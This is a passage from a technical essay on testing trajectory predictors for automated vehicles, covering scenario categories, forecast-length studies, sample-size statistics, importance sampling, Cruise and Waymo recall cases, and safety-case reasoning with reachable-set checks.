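MotionCNN was the best predictor for the selected vehicles and the worst for the rest. If the 7% also holds for vehicles alone, the average error over all vehicles is about 0.87 metres for constant velocity and 0.85 for MotionCNN. The two therefore look about equally good, although MotionCNN's error on the selected vehicles is less than 40% of constant velocity's.

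The paper attributes the reversal to a difference in training data. MotionCNN had trained only on the selected trajectories, and the LSTM on all of them. More than half of all the road users stood still throughout, but only about 0.1% of the selected ones did, so MotionCNN had trained on almost no parked cars. For stationary vehicles, even the best of its six forecasts ended nearly 2 metres from the true position, averaged over forecast lengths from 0.1 to 7.6 seconds, and a planner might brake for such a forecast. The comparison is good evidence that a competition score can hide a basic fault, but weak evidence about the two network designs, because they were trained on different data.

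Sorting vehicles by type of movement can still give misleading results. Constant velocity had the lowest error for vehicles that were about to start moving, although it never predicts that a stationary vehicle will start. Many of these vehicles presumably waited for most of the eight seconds, so predicting that they would stay put was nearly right. For vehicles that had come into view only 0.1 seconds earlier, such as a van emerging from behind a truck, constant velocity was off by 1.3 metres and MotionCNN by 2.7. A test set in which every vehicle has a full history would not show this difference.

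In *Beyond ADE and FDE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort scenes by their surroundings instead. They ran one predictor, AgentFormer, on about 9,000 nuScenes samples, with and without a map. According to the abstract, the paper measures the influence of nearby and distant road users, but the experiments vary the number of road users and the shape of the road. The errors below are for three-second forecasts with the map.

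| Scene | ADE |
|---|---|
| 1 road user | 2.07 m |
| 2–3 | 2.02 m |
| 4–8 | 1.86 m |
| 9 or more | 1.82 m |
| Straight road | 1.82 m |
| Curved road | 2.26 m |

Predictors do worse on curves, as expected, but their errors fall as the number of vehicles rises. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that crowded scenes help prediction, but slower traffic, which also keeps errors small, may explain it just as well. Counting vehicles is a poor way to find dangerous scenes, since a motorway merge with one van can be far more critical than a jam with twenty cars. Their framework sensibly accepts only predictors that do well in every category, but it sets no maximum acceptable error.

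For highway tests, the useful scenario categories are probably those that change what the planner has to do, such as a cut-in with a closing gap, a merge with a vehicle alongside, a late detection, or a queue ahead. Each category needs its own result and enough runs to support it.

### Deriving the forecast length from the drive

The scenario set also determines how far ahead the predictor must forecast. Studies forecast at most five seconds ahead on highD or exiD, six on nuScenes and eight on Waymo's recordings. In *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2024) point out that these limits come from the length of the recorded tracks and from convention in earlier papers, and they instead derive the forecast length from the ego vehicle's driving.

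In one simulation study, the car approaches a pedestrian who crosses from the right. The study combined three car speeds, 100 walking speeds and 22 forecast lengths from 0 to 20 seconds, for 6,600 runs. The planner received perfect forecasts, which differed only in length.

| Aim | Forecast length |
|---|---|
| No collisions | 0.8 s at 30 km/h, 1.2 s at 40 km/h, 1.6 s at 50 km/h |
| Least delay | 7–8 s |
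| Most comfortable braking | 10 s at 30 km/h, 15 s at 40 and 50 km/h |
| Best compromise between comfort and delay | 11.8 s |

A forecast just long enough to prevent collisions was close to the worst choice for travel time. At 50 km/h, the pedestrian delayed the car by 17.5% with a 1.8-second forecast and by 9.8% with an 8-second forecast, probably because a car with a short forecast brakes late and hard and then has to regain its speed.

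As a general guideline, the team recommends forecasting 11.8 seconds ahead in traffic with crossing pedestrians. This figure comes from weighting comfort and travel time equally at all three speeds. With weights for a food delivery vehicle, which carries no passengers, the best length was 7.9 seconds, and for a taxi passenger in no hurry it was 14.8. Very long forecasts also slowed the planner. At 20 seconds, it updated fewer than ten times a second, and the car's acceleration began to oscillate.

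None of these numbers carries over to highways unchanged. If the ego vehicle closes on an obstacle at speed $\Delta v$ and first learns of the conflict $h$ seconds ahead, it has $\Delta v \cdot h$ metres left, and the formula for the braking needed in the earlier cut-in example becomes

$$a = \frac{\Delta v}{2h}$$

At 50 km/h and 1.6 seconds, the required braking is 4.3 m/s². With the same braking, a motorway car needs 1.3 seconds if it closes on a cut-in at 11 metres per second, but 3.8 seconds if it approaches a stationary queue at 33 metres per second. Keeping braking within the study's comfortable range, below 0.9 m/s², raises these times to about 6 and 18 seconds. In a merge, the car must also allow for the van coming from behind, which this formula leaves out.

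The assumption of perfect forecasts matters more as forecast length grows. Real forecasts get worse with every second, so beyond some point a longer one may only give the planner wrong positions to avoid. The team acknowledges this limitation. The method suits highways well, since the merge can be run with forecasts of two, three, five and eight seconds to find the length at which the driving stops improving.

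### What 50 runs can establish

The studies of prediction error described earlier used 50 scenes per experiment. If the true collision rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in 50 runs is $(1-p)^{50}$. This falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} = 0.058$$

A car that completes 50 runs without a collision could still, at 95% confidence, crash in as many as 5.8% of such scenes, or about one in seventeen. For larger samples of $n$ runs, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$. When there are collisions, the confidence interval has both a lower and an upper limit.

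| Collisions in 50 runs | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 5.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 4 | 8% | 2.2% to 19.2% |

The intervals for one and four collisions mostly overlap. To show that the collision rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs without a collision, or 473 runs with at most one.

All of this assumes that the scenarios are independent, which the Warwick merging scenarios were not. If 50 runs come from only ten merges, they may provide little more information than ten independent runs. With ten independent runs and no collisions, the upper limit on the collision rate is 26%. Repeating a scenario in a simulator without randomness adds no information.

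### Comparing two predictors on the same scenes

Overlapping confidence intervals do not show whether one predictor is better than another, because both are usually tested on the same scenes. Some scenes are hard for any car, which widens both intervals without affecting the comparison. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by using only the scenes where the two predictors' outcomes differ.

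Suppose a simulated car drives the same 500 scenes with each of two predictors, and crashes in 40 with A and 25 with B. A test that treats these as two separate samples gives a p-value of 0.054, so the difference could be chance. But if the car crashed with both predictors in 22 of the scenes, then it crashed only with A in 18 and only with B in three. If the predictors were equally good, each of these 21 scenes would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.0015, so the scene-by-scene comparison gives strong evidence for B.

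This is McNemar's test, and it shows that 50 scenes can decide little. Even if all the scenes where the outcomes differ favour the same predictor, it takes at least six of them to bring the p-value below 0.05. MTR and MTR-Mini, with four collisions and one, can differ in at most five scenes, and their p-value is at least 0.25. For driving scores, the tester can subtract one predictor's score from the other's in each scene and test whether the average difference is zero. Publishing per-scene results in papers would make both tests possible with almost no extra work.

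### Sampling the dangerous cut-ins more often

Rare crashes need many more runs. Zhao and colleagues give the number of plain random runs needed to estimate a probability $\gamma$ to within a relative error $\beta$:

$$n \geq \frac{z^2}{\beta^2} \cdot \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

Here $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an error of 20%, the tester needs about $96/\gamma$ runs, enough to see about 96 crashes. If one in 10,000 cut-ins ends in a crash, that is nearly a million runs.

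Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. If $f(x)$ is the real probability of scenario $x$ and $f^*(x)$ is its probability in the test, each crash counts with the weight $L(x) = f(x)/f^*(x)$:

$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,L(x_i)$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

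Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is sharp, and the car crashes in 10% of sharp cut-ins and in no others. The true rate is then one in 10,000. The tester makes half of the cut-ins sharp, so each sharp one gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 are sharp and 50 end in a crash, and the estimate is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.0001$$

which is correct. Plain sampling would need about 530,000 runs for the same precision.

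The method is less reliable if the predictor also fails somewhere unexpected. Suppose the car crashes once in an ordinary cut-in, perhaps because the predictor misread a trailer. Ordinary cut-ins have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so this one crash raises the estimate more than twentyfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0021. If no such crash occurs in the 500 ordinary runs, the estimate stays low and looks precise. Importance sampling works best when the tester already knows what makes a scenario dangerous, which is reasonable to assume for a braking system that reacts to time to collision but riskier to assume for a neural network.

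Zhao and colleagues use a program to find the test distribution. It simulates a batch of cut-ins, shifts the distribution towards those that ended badly, and repeats. To estimate how often the ego vehicle came too close to the other car, they needed 364 weighted runs instead of 5,900 unweighted ones. For crashes, they report that 4,020 simulated miles were equivalent to 47 million miles of normal driving, about 11,700 times as many.

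That headline factor combines the saving from skipping the miles between cut-ins with the saving from needing fewer runs. Closing cut-ins occurred only once every 7.6 miles in the recordings, so simulating only cut-ins skips most of the distance. For the near approaches, the saving was 2,770-fold in miles but only 16-fold in runs. The car in this study had no trajectory predictor, just adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) applies importance sampling to a harder cut-in, in which another car follows close behind the ego vehicle, so the ego vehicle can't safely brake hard in response to every forecast.

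### Measuring a share of the scenario space

Importance sampling needs the real probabilities $f(x)$, and for many manoeuvres nobody has enough recordings to estimate them. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, propose doing without them. They define the space of all scenarios within physical limits, draw from it uniformly, and report the share that turns out dangerous:

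$$\text{dangerous share} = \frac{\text{vol}(\mathcal{D})}{\text{vol}(\Omega)}$$

$\Omega$ is the whole space, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the part where the lowest time to collision is at or below a threshold, such as one second. To keep the space manageable, every situation is reduced to at most three lanes and six surrounding vehicles, with a slip road treated as a lane of limited length.

In a single-lane test, Zhou and colleagues varied gaps from 5 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second. Using up to a million random draws, they estimated that 17.2% of five-second scenarios were dangerous. For very short scenarios, where they could also compute the volume exactly, random sampling was accurate to about 1%. They stress that the 17.2% is not a crash rate. It includes hopeless cases, such as approaching a stationary car at 40 metres per second from 5 metres away.

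They argue that cars can still be ranked by the share of the scenario space in which they fail, and that for highly automated cars this ranking will roughly match a ranking by crash rate. Their argument requires that the scenarios in which only one of the two cars being compared fails are all about equally likely, which need not be true. If car A fails in 1% of the space and car B in a different 2%, A ranks first. But if A's failures happen in ordinary merges and B's involve a lorry reversing on the motorway, A will crash far more often.

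The team also ranked six production cars, using simple formulas fitted to recordings of their cruise control. The car with the shortest fitted following gap, under half a second, ranked safest. Its formula barely responds to the gap, so the fitted value may be a poor guide to how closely the car really follows. The six cars rank in the same order on safety as on a single parameter, which sets how strongly each car responds to a difference in speed.

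The method is also not a good test of whether a trajectory predictor helps the car merge. The surrounding vehicles choose their actions at random at every step, so no predictor can forecast them, and one that has learned how people drive would have no advantage over one that assumes constant velocity. A scenario also ends when the ego vehicle changes lane, and what follows counts as a new one, so the measure doesn't penalise the choice of a bad gap. The method could still help to check which combinations of gap and speed a test set has left out.

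### Simulated crash rates and human ones

*TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 episodes of simulated everyday traffic to test the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The module received the true positions of everything around it and crashed once every 240 miles on average. The paper's figure for human drivers is one crash per 538,000 miles, more than 2,000 times as far. A difference this large is easy to establish, but showing that a car is as safe as a human driver takes much more driving because human crashes are so rare.

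England's motorways had 1.29 deaths and serious injuries per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to National Highways' *2024 Road safety performance overview*. Germany had 17,755 motorway accidents with injuries in 2022 and about 230 billion vehicle kilometres a year, according to *Motorway* by UDV, the insurers' accident research body. The last column of the table shows how far a car would have to drive without any such event to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human rate.

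| Human benchmark | Average distance per event | Event-free distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash, all US roads, 2013 | 0.53 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Accident with injury, German motorways | 8 million miles | 24 million miles |
| Person killed or seriously injured, English motorways | 78 million miles | 230 million miles |

A ten-second merge at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres, so 50 merges cover 15 kilometres. Matching the German figure would take about 130 million merges without a crash. Simulating them at real-time speed would take 41 years on one computer, or about 15 days on a thousand. A large company could afford this, and importance sampling would reduce the cost.

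The harder problem is that the crash rate, however precise, would apply only to simulated traffic. An error in how often simulated drivers make room, too small to notice in 50 runs, could completely change a rate of one in several million. The motorway average is also only an approximate benchmark, because accidents cluster at slip roads and roadworks, as UDV notes. The risk per kilometre of merging is therefore probably higher than that average, and a fair comparison would need the human crash rate per merge.

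### Situations that nobody included

More runs narrow the interval only for the situations in the set. In the cut-in model of Zhao and colleagues, the other car keeps a constant speed while it changes lane. A car that cuts in and then brakes hard for a queue has a probability of zero in this model, so no number of runs will produce it. Simulated everyday traffic can produce combinations that no tester wrote down, but only from behaviour that the traffic model contains.

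Recordings have gaps too. The competition data that Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues sorted contained no pedestrians or cyclists who stood still during the observation period and then either stayed or set off. Such data can't be used to compare how predictors handle a person waiting at the kerb. Listing the empty categories lets testers fill them, but the list can include only categories that someone has thought of.

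A tester can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge roughly what a set of recorded merges is missing. If the tester sorts the merges into types, the share of future merges that belong to a new type is approximately the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of merges. With 10,000 merges and 20 types seen once, about 0.2% of future merges on the same roads would be of a new type. If the car crashed in one in a hundred of those, new types alone would cause a crash every 50,000 merges. Human drivers cover the distance of nearly three million such merges between police-reported crashes. The Good–Turing estimate depends on how finely the tester divides the types, and it does not apply to other roads or weather.

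## Failures on real roads

In three recalls of American robotaxis, the manufacturer blamed crashes on a wrong prediction. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describing the defect, the events behind it and the remedy. Robotaxi companies own their cars, so a recall usually means a software update, and in these three cases the company had installed the update before filing the report. The companies wrote these accounts themselves and gave much more detail about the crashes than about how the fixes were tested.

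### A left turn across a speeding car

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. Another car was coming towards it at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a frontal collision, and the Cruise car stopped in the intersection. The other car then left the turn lane, drove straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

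The car's lane suggested a right turn, but at 40 mph it was going too fast to make one. On a corner with a radius of 12 metres, turning at that speed would need a sideways acceleration of about 27 m/s², nearly three times gravity. The driver would first have had to slow to roughly 7 m/s, which takes 34 metres of braking at 4 m/s². It is unclear from the filing whether the forecast included that braking, or whether the predictor also gave some probability to the car going straight on. If the predictor did consider that possibility, a planner that prepares for several futures might have waited before crossing.

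Cruise's explanation is not entirely consistent. The company says the car had to choose between two risks and took the one less likely to end in a serious collision. It also says the updated software "would have selected a different path that averted the collision", so a better choice must have existed at some point in the turn. ABC17 News' *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* reports that a spokeswoman declined to say what the Cruise car could have done differently. The police report put most of the blame on the other driver.

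Cruise disabled such left turns across its fleet and reduced the area where the cars drove. On 6 July, it released an update that improved prediction in similar conditions, then gradually brought the turns back. The recall covered 80 cars. Cruise did not name a test method in the filing, but the statement about a different path suggests that it reran the scene with the new software. If it used log replay, the rerun would not show how the other driver would have responded.

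Random sampling would almost certainly have missed this case. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. At that rate, a test of 50 random left turns would have a 0.04% chance of including one, and a tester would need about 370,000 turns for a 95% chance. To test for it, someone would have had to write the scenario deliberately, with a car that speeds along a turn lane and doesn't turn.

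The simulated traffic could also have hidden the flaw. nuPlan's rule-based vehicles follow the centre line of their lane, so the oncoming car would have turned right, as predicted. Even if the crash had happened in the test, nuPlan's scoring would probably not have penalised it, because a stationary ego vehicle is never counted as at fault. Perfect perception would have made little difference, since the software had apparently detected the other car's position and speed correctly.

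### A bus with a hidden front section

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus (two sections connected by a flexible joint) pulled out of a stop in front of another Cruise car. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software at first tracked both sections. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car therefore braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (4.5 metres per second), according to The Robot Report.

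The delay that caused the crash may have been very short. If the bus had stopped and the car was braking at 5 m/s², another 2 metres of room would have prevented contact. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers that distance in a fifth of a second.

A software release on 12 January 2023 introduced the fault, so the cars drove with it for 70 days before the crash. Cruise updated all 300 affected cars two days after the crash and finished its investigation four days later. In the filing, Cruise says it "has determined" that the problem would not recur, but doesn't explain how it determined this. Road driving can't have established it in two days. If a fault occurs once in 70 days of fleet driving, the same fleet would have to drive for about 210 days without a repeat to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. The evidence must have come from simulation, replay or analysis of the code.

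Many closed-loop tests would have missed this fault because they idealise perception, so the front of the bus never disappears. A simulator that represents the bus as a single rectangle cannot hide the front section separately. Replayed traffic would still have been realistic enough, because the bus did not need to react to the car behind it, and nuPlan's rules would have counted the crash as the ego vehicle's fault. The fault came with a new release, so Cruise could have caught it by rerunning a fixed set of scenes before every release, provided that one of them hid part of an articulated vehicle.

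### Two robotaxis and one pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was towing a pickup truck along a centre turn lane. The pickup faced backwards and hung at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

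Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that the software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way, because such a vehicle stays at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it. The report does not give the predicted path or the planner's response. The predictor may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck and clear the lane, in which case the planner would not have needed to slow down.

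Waymo updated its 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January. According to the filing, Waymo "developed and evaluated" the update, and its *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes the testing as rigorous, but neither document explains what the testing involved.

The second contact illustrates that cars in a fleet do not fail independently. Two cars with the same software will probably make the same mistake when they meet the same strange obstacle, whereas two human drivers may well react differently. A single fault can therefore cause several crashes before anyone can correct it.

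If a closed-loop test missed this fault, the most likely reasons would be gaps in its scenario set and traffic model. Simulated vehicles usually move roughly in the direction their wheels allow, so a simulator would not generate a pickup dragged at an angle unless someone had modelled towing. Log replay could reproduce one only if a car had already recorded it. If the test had included such a scene, it would probably have exposed the fault even with idealised perception, because the simulator would have supplied the pickup's unusual angle correctly.

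### How simple extrapolation would have done

A constant-velocity forecast might have worked better in at least two of these crashes. The speeding car continued roughly straight ahead, and the pickup kept moving along the road regardless of which way it faced. A constant-velocity forecast would have overestimated how far the slowing bus would travel, but updating it with the rear section's measured speed would have accounted for the slowdown.

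This is a weak argument for replacing learned predictors, because the filings include only cases in which the car's predictor failed, and almost any alternative would look good on such a list. But it does suggest an easy way to find test scenes. Developers can search their fleet's recordings for moments when the learned forecast and simple extrapolation disagree, and only one of them puts another vehicle in the ego vehicle's path.

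### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo's freeway recalls in 2026 concern closed lanes and traffic control, and Waymo does not attribute them to wrong forecasts of other vehicles.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

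Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events. In June, it began installing an update that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

The update did not solve the problem. Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the later recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

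On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited two incidents. Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and a car tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The ban covers both deployment and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026) and will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo also stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country.

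On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November but was still developing the remedy for closed lanes when it filed.

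| Recall | Vehicles | Incidents described |
|---|---|---|
| June: freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 (6 in Phoenix, 7 in the Bay Area) |
| November: closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 (8 up to 6 November, 3 on 9 November) |
| November: manual traffic control | 4,488 | 1 collision |

The June recall covers only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway operation, while the November recalls appear to cover the whole fleet, including sixth-generation cars. The June count is a minimum, because the filing also mentions an unspecified number of "other events". Sources differ on the date of the Highway 101 entries. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, which would place them among the first eight incidents, whereas Rivers' account fits the three on 9 November. The total for the closed-lane recall is 11 either way.

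Another Waymo remedy may have failed in a similar way. NHTSA is investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to keep the company's cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. These cases are a good reason not to assume that an installed update has fixed a fault.

### Why a merging test would miss the freeway failures

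A better trajectory predictor would not have kept these cars out of closed lanes. A closed lane may have no vehicles for hundreds of metres, so even perfect forecasts would show it as free space. A test of merging and following would normally include no closures.

A tester who adds lane closures to the scenario set would also have to make entering a closed lane a hard failure, like an at-fault collision. Under nuPlan's rules, a car that slips between two cones and drives on steadily has no collision, a comfortable ride and good progress. It also stays in the drivable area if the map still shows the lane as open. It could outscore a car that waits in the queue beside it.

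The scenarios would also need another hazard for the car to avoid, because part of the fault lay in how the software ranked a construction zone against other hazards. A row of cones on an otherwise empty road might not reveal this. Idealised perception would hide the other part of the fault, which lay in recognising a closure. If the simulator gave the software the lane closure as an input, the test would check only whether the car stayed out of the closed lane.

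According to Rivers, the car on Highway 280 briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were creating a rolling roadblock. The incident involved other vehicles, but it was not clearly a forecasting error. A perfect forecast of the police cars' positions could have made it worse by identifying exactly where there was room to pass. The car's software needed to detect that passing was not allowed. Log replay could reproduce the roadblock, but a test that rewarded progress without penalising overtaking would favour the wrong behaviour.

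For manual traffic control, the scenario set would need an officer who gives an instruction and then disappears from view. As with the articulated bus, a simulator in which everything is always visible could not test this case.

### What the failures say about crash rates

Recalls can't give a failure rate because they include only the events that a company or NHTSA decided to treat as a safety defect. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) says that the company filed a recall over the left-turn crash because NHTSA suggested it. That crash is the only one of the three prediction cases with a useful denominator, but one event in 123,560 turns is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 22,000 to one in 5 million.

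The most recent comparison with human drivers, cited by Rivers, is Waymo's own claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes. The percentage alone doesn't show how many crashes it is based on, but even a small number could support a large difference. For example, if human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had two, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 82% to 99%. By 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, compared with just over 10 million at the time of the pickup recall.

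The freeway incidents are consistent with the 95% figure, because a fleet can crash rarely and still put road workers in danger. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents, and its June filing mentions none in the earlier 13, so a crash rate would not include these events.

An average over the whole fleet is also a poor measure of performance on freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. A good record on city streets could therefore hide a weaker one on freeways. The companies also withdrew their cars from situations that had gone badly, as Cruise did with left turns and Waymo with freeways. This is sensible, but a fleet's crash rate then partly reflects the company's decisions about where to drive, so it can't show how well the trajectory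 predictor works.

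## What safety cases and regulators require beyond a simulated pass

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A simulated pass can be part of that evidence, but it covers only one predictor with one planner in one simulator. The safety case has to cover the whole car on real roads, so it also needs several claims connecting the simulated result to real driving, each with its own evidence.

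### From a passed test to an acceptable car

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. With this predictor and planner, the simulated car meets the criteria | Collision, comfort and progress results for each type of scenario, with the pass mark fixed beforehand |
| 2. The real car would have driven much the same way | The same manoeuvres driven in simulation and on a track or road, and compared |
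| 3. The scenarios cover the roads and traffic where the car will operate | Data on how often each situation occurs there, and a search for missing ones |
| 4. The rest of the car works, and copes when a part fails | Tests of perception, braking and computing delay, with deliberately introduced faults |
| 5. The remaining risk is acceptable | A comparison with human drivers or another stated limit |
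| 6. All of this stays true after release | Monitoring on the road, and a rule for what to retest after each update |

The claims depend on each other, so a strong result for one can't make up for a weak result for another. If a developer is 95% sure of each claim and the doubts are independent, it can be only 74% sure that all six hold. A million more simulated merges would strengthen the first claim and perhaps the third, but not the second.

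### Turning a hazard into a requirement on the predictor

Safety cases usually state requirements for the whole vehicle, for instance that it must not run into a car that cuts in. Engineers test a learned component against its own measures, such as displacement error. In *The Missing Link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) argue that safety cases for perception lacked a link between the two. With their template, engineers start from a hazard, identify the patterns of misperception that could cause it, and set a limit on how often the component may produce them. The paper is about perception, but the same reasoning can be tried on a predictor.

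In the earlier cut-in example, the ego vehicle drives at 33 metres per second and a car at 22 metres per second enters its lane 40 metres ahead. The hazard is a rear-end collision. Suppose the developer wants to avoid it without braking harder than 4 m/s², which is possible on most wet roads, and with 5 metres to spare. Suppose also that perception, planning and the brakes together take 0.6 seconds. The latest moment at which the forecast must show the car in the ego vehicle's lane, counted from when the car crosses the marking, is then

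$$t_{\text{latest}} = \frac{g - m - (\Delta v)^2/2b}{\Delta v} - t_{\text{rest}}$$

where $g$ is the gap at the crossing, $m$ the 5-metre margin, $\Delta v$ the closing speed of 11 metres per second, $b$ the braking limit and $t_{\text{rest}}$ the 0.6 seconds.

| Gap as the car crosses the marking | Latest moment for a correct forecast |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 1.2 s after the crossing |
| 30 m | 0.3 s after |
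| 25 m | 0.2 s before |
| 20 m | 0.6 s before |

Unlike a limit on displacement error, this requirement depends on the situation and on how long errors persist. The same predictor can be 1.2 seconds late at 40 metres but has to be early at 20. If it updates ten times a second, one wrong forecast at 40 metres is harmless, but twelve in a row use up the 1.2 seconds.

The developer then has to decide how often the predictor may be late. Suppose the target is at most one such crash in 100 million kilometres, sharp cut-ins occur once every 1,000 kilometres, and one late forecast in ten ends in a crash. The car will meet 100,000 sharp cut-ins over that distance, so the predictor may be late for at most ten of them, or one in 10,000. These inputs are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain, but the calculation lets a reviewer see each assumption and object to it.

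A separate emergency brake would relax the limit. If it prevented 99 of every 100 crashes that late forecasts would otherwise cause, the predictor could be late a hundred times as often. This holds only if the brake and the predictor fail independently, and they may not if both rely on the same camera or the same tracked position.

Perception has to detect a pedestrian who is already there, but prediction may also have to anticipate a driver who will cut in 0.6 seconds from now and has given no sign of it. No predictor can reliably meet the 20-metre requirement in that case, so the developer has to give part of the job to the planner, for example by having the car slow down before it passes a queue from which someone may pull out. Identifying a requirement that no component can meet is useful because the developer learns early that the design needs to change.

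Simon Burton's *A Causal Model of Safety Assurance for Machine Learning* (2022) addresses the next problem, which is how to support a limit as low as one in 10,000. A test on recorded cut-ins gives a failure rate, but the recordings may differ from the roads where the car will drive. Burton therefore bases the safety argument on the causes of failure as well as on measured performance. For the cut-in, a causal chain might run like this:

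1. The training data contains few drivers who drift slowly towards the marking before they cut in.
2. The predictor has therefore not learned to treat a slow drift as a warning.
3. It forecasts that such a car will stay in its lane until half of it is across the marking.
4. The ego vehicle brakes too late.

The developer can gather different evidence for each step by counting slow drifts in the training data, testing the predictor on drifts of varying speed, measuring how late its forecasts are, and running the closed-loop test to see whether the car still stops. If more training data reduces the delay as expected, the developer has some reason to think it has found the cause. A lower failure rate alone is not enough, since it could come from an easier test set. The approach helps less when a neural network fails for a reason nobody suspected, because the developer then has no chain to investigate.

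### Limiting what a wrong forecast can do

A developer can also accept that the predictor will sometimes be wrong and add a check that doesn't use its forecasts. A reachable-set check computes every position another vehicle could occupy, given limits on how hard it can brake and accelerate. For a vehicle at position $x_0$ with speed $v_0$, maximum braking $b$ and maximum acceleration $a$, the positions along the road after $t$ seconds are

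$$x_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2} b t^2 \;\leq\; x(t) \;\leq\; x_0 + v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

until the vehicle could have stopped. With $b$ = 8 and $a$ = 3 m/s², a car at 22 metres per second could be anywhere in a stretch of 22 metres after two seconds and 49 metres after three.

The planner still uses the predictor to choose an efficient path. Before the ego vehicle drives each section of that path, the checker searches for a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking in lane, that would start at the end of the section and stay clear of all the reachable sets. If the checker finds one, the car proceeds. Otherwise, the car carries out the fallback that the checker verified in the previous round. The car therefore always has a safe fallback, provided it starts with one.

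*Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested such a layer in critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The car drove only safe trajectories even when its planner ignored other road users, which is strong evidence that the guarantee doesn't depend on good forecasts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) used the same kind of check to remove unsafe actions from the choices of a lane-changing agent, which learned by trial and error on recorded motorway traffic. The agent caused no collisions in training or testing.

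"Caused" is the important word. To follow another vehicle safely whatever it does, the ego vehicle needs a gap of

$$d = v_e\,\delta + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

where $v_e$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the leading vehicle, $b_e$ and $b_l$ their braking, and $\delta$ the ego vehicle's reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and braking of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 for the other, the cut-in at 33 and 22 metres per second needs 70 metres. The car cut in at 40.

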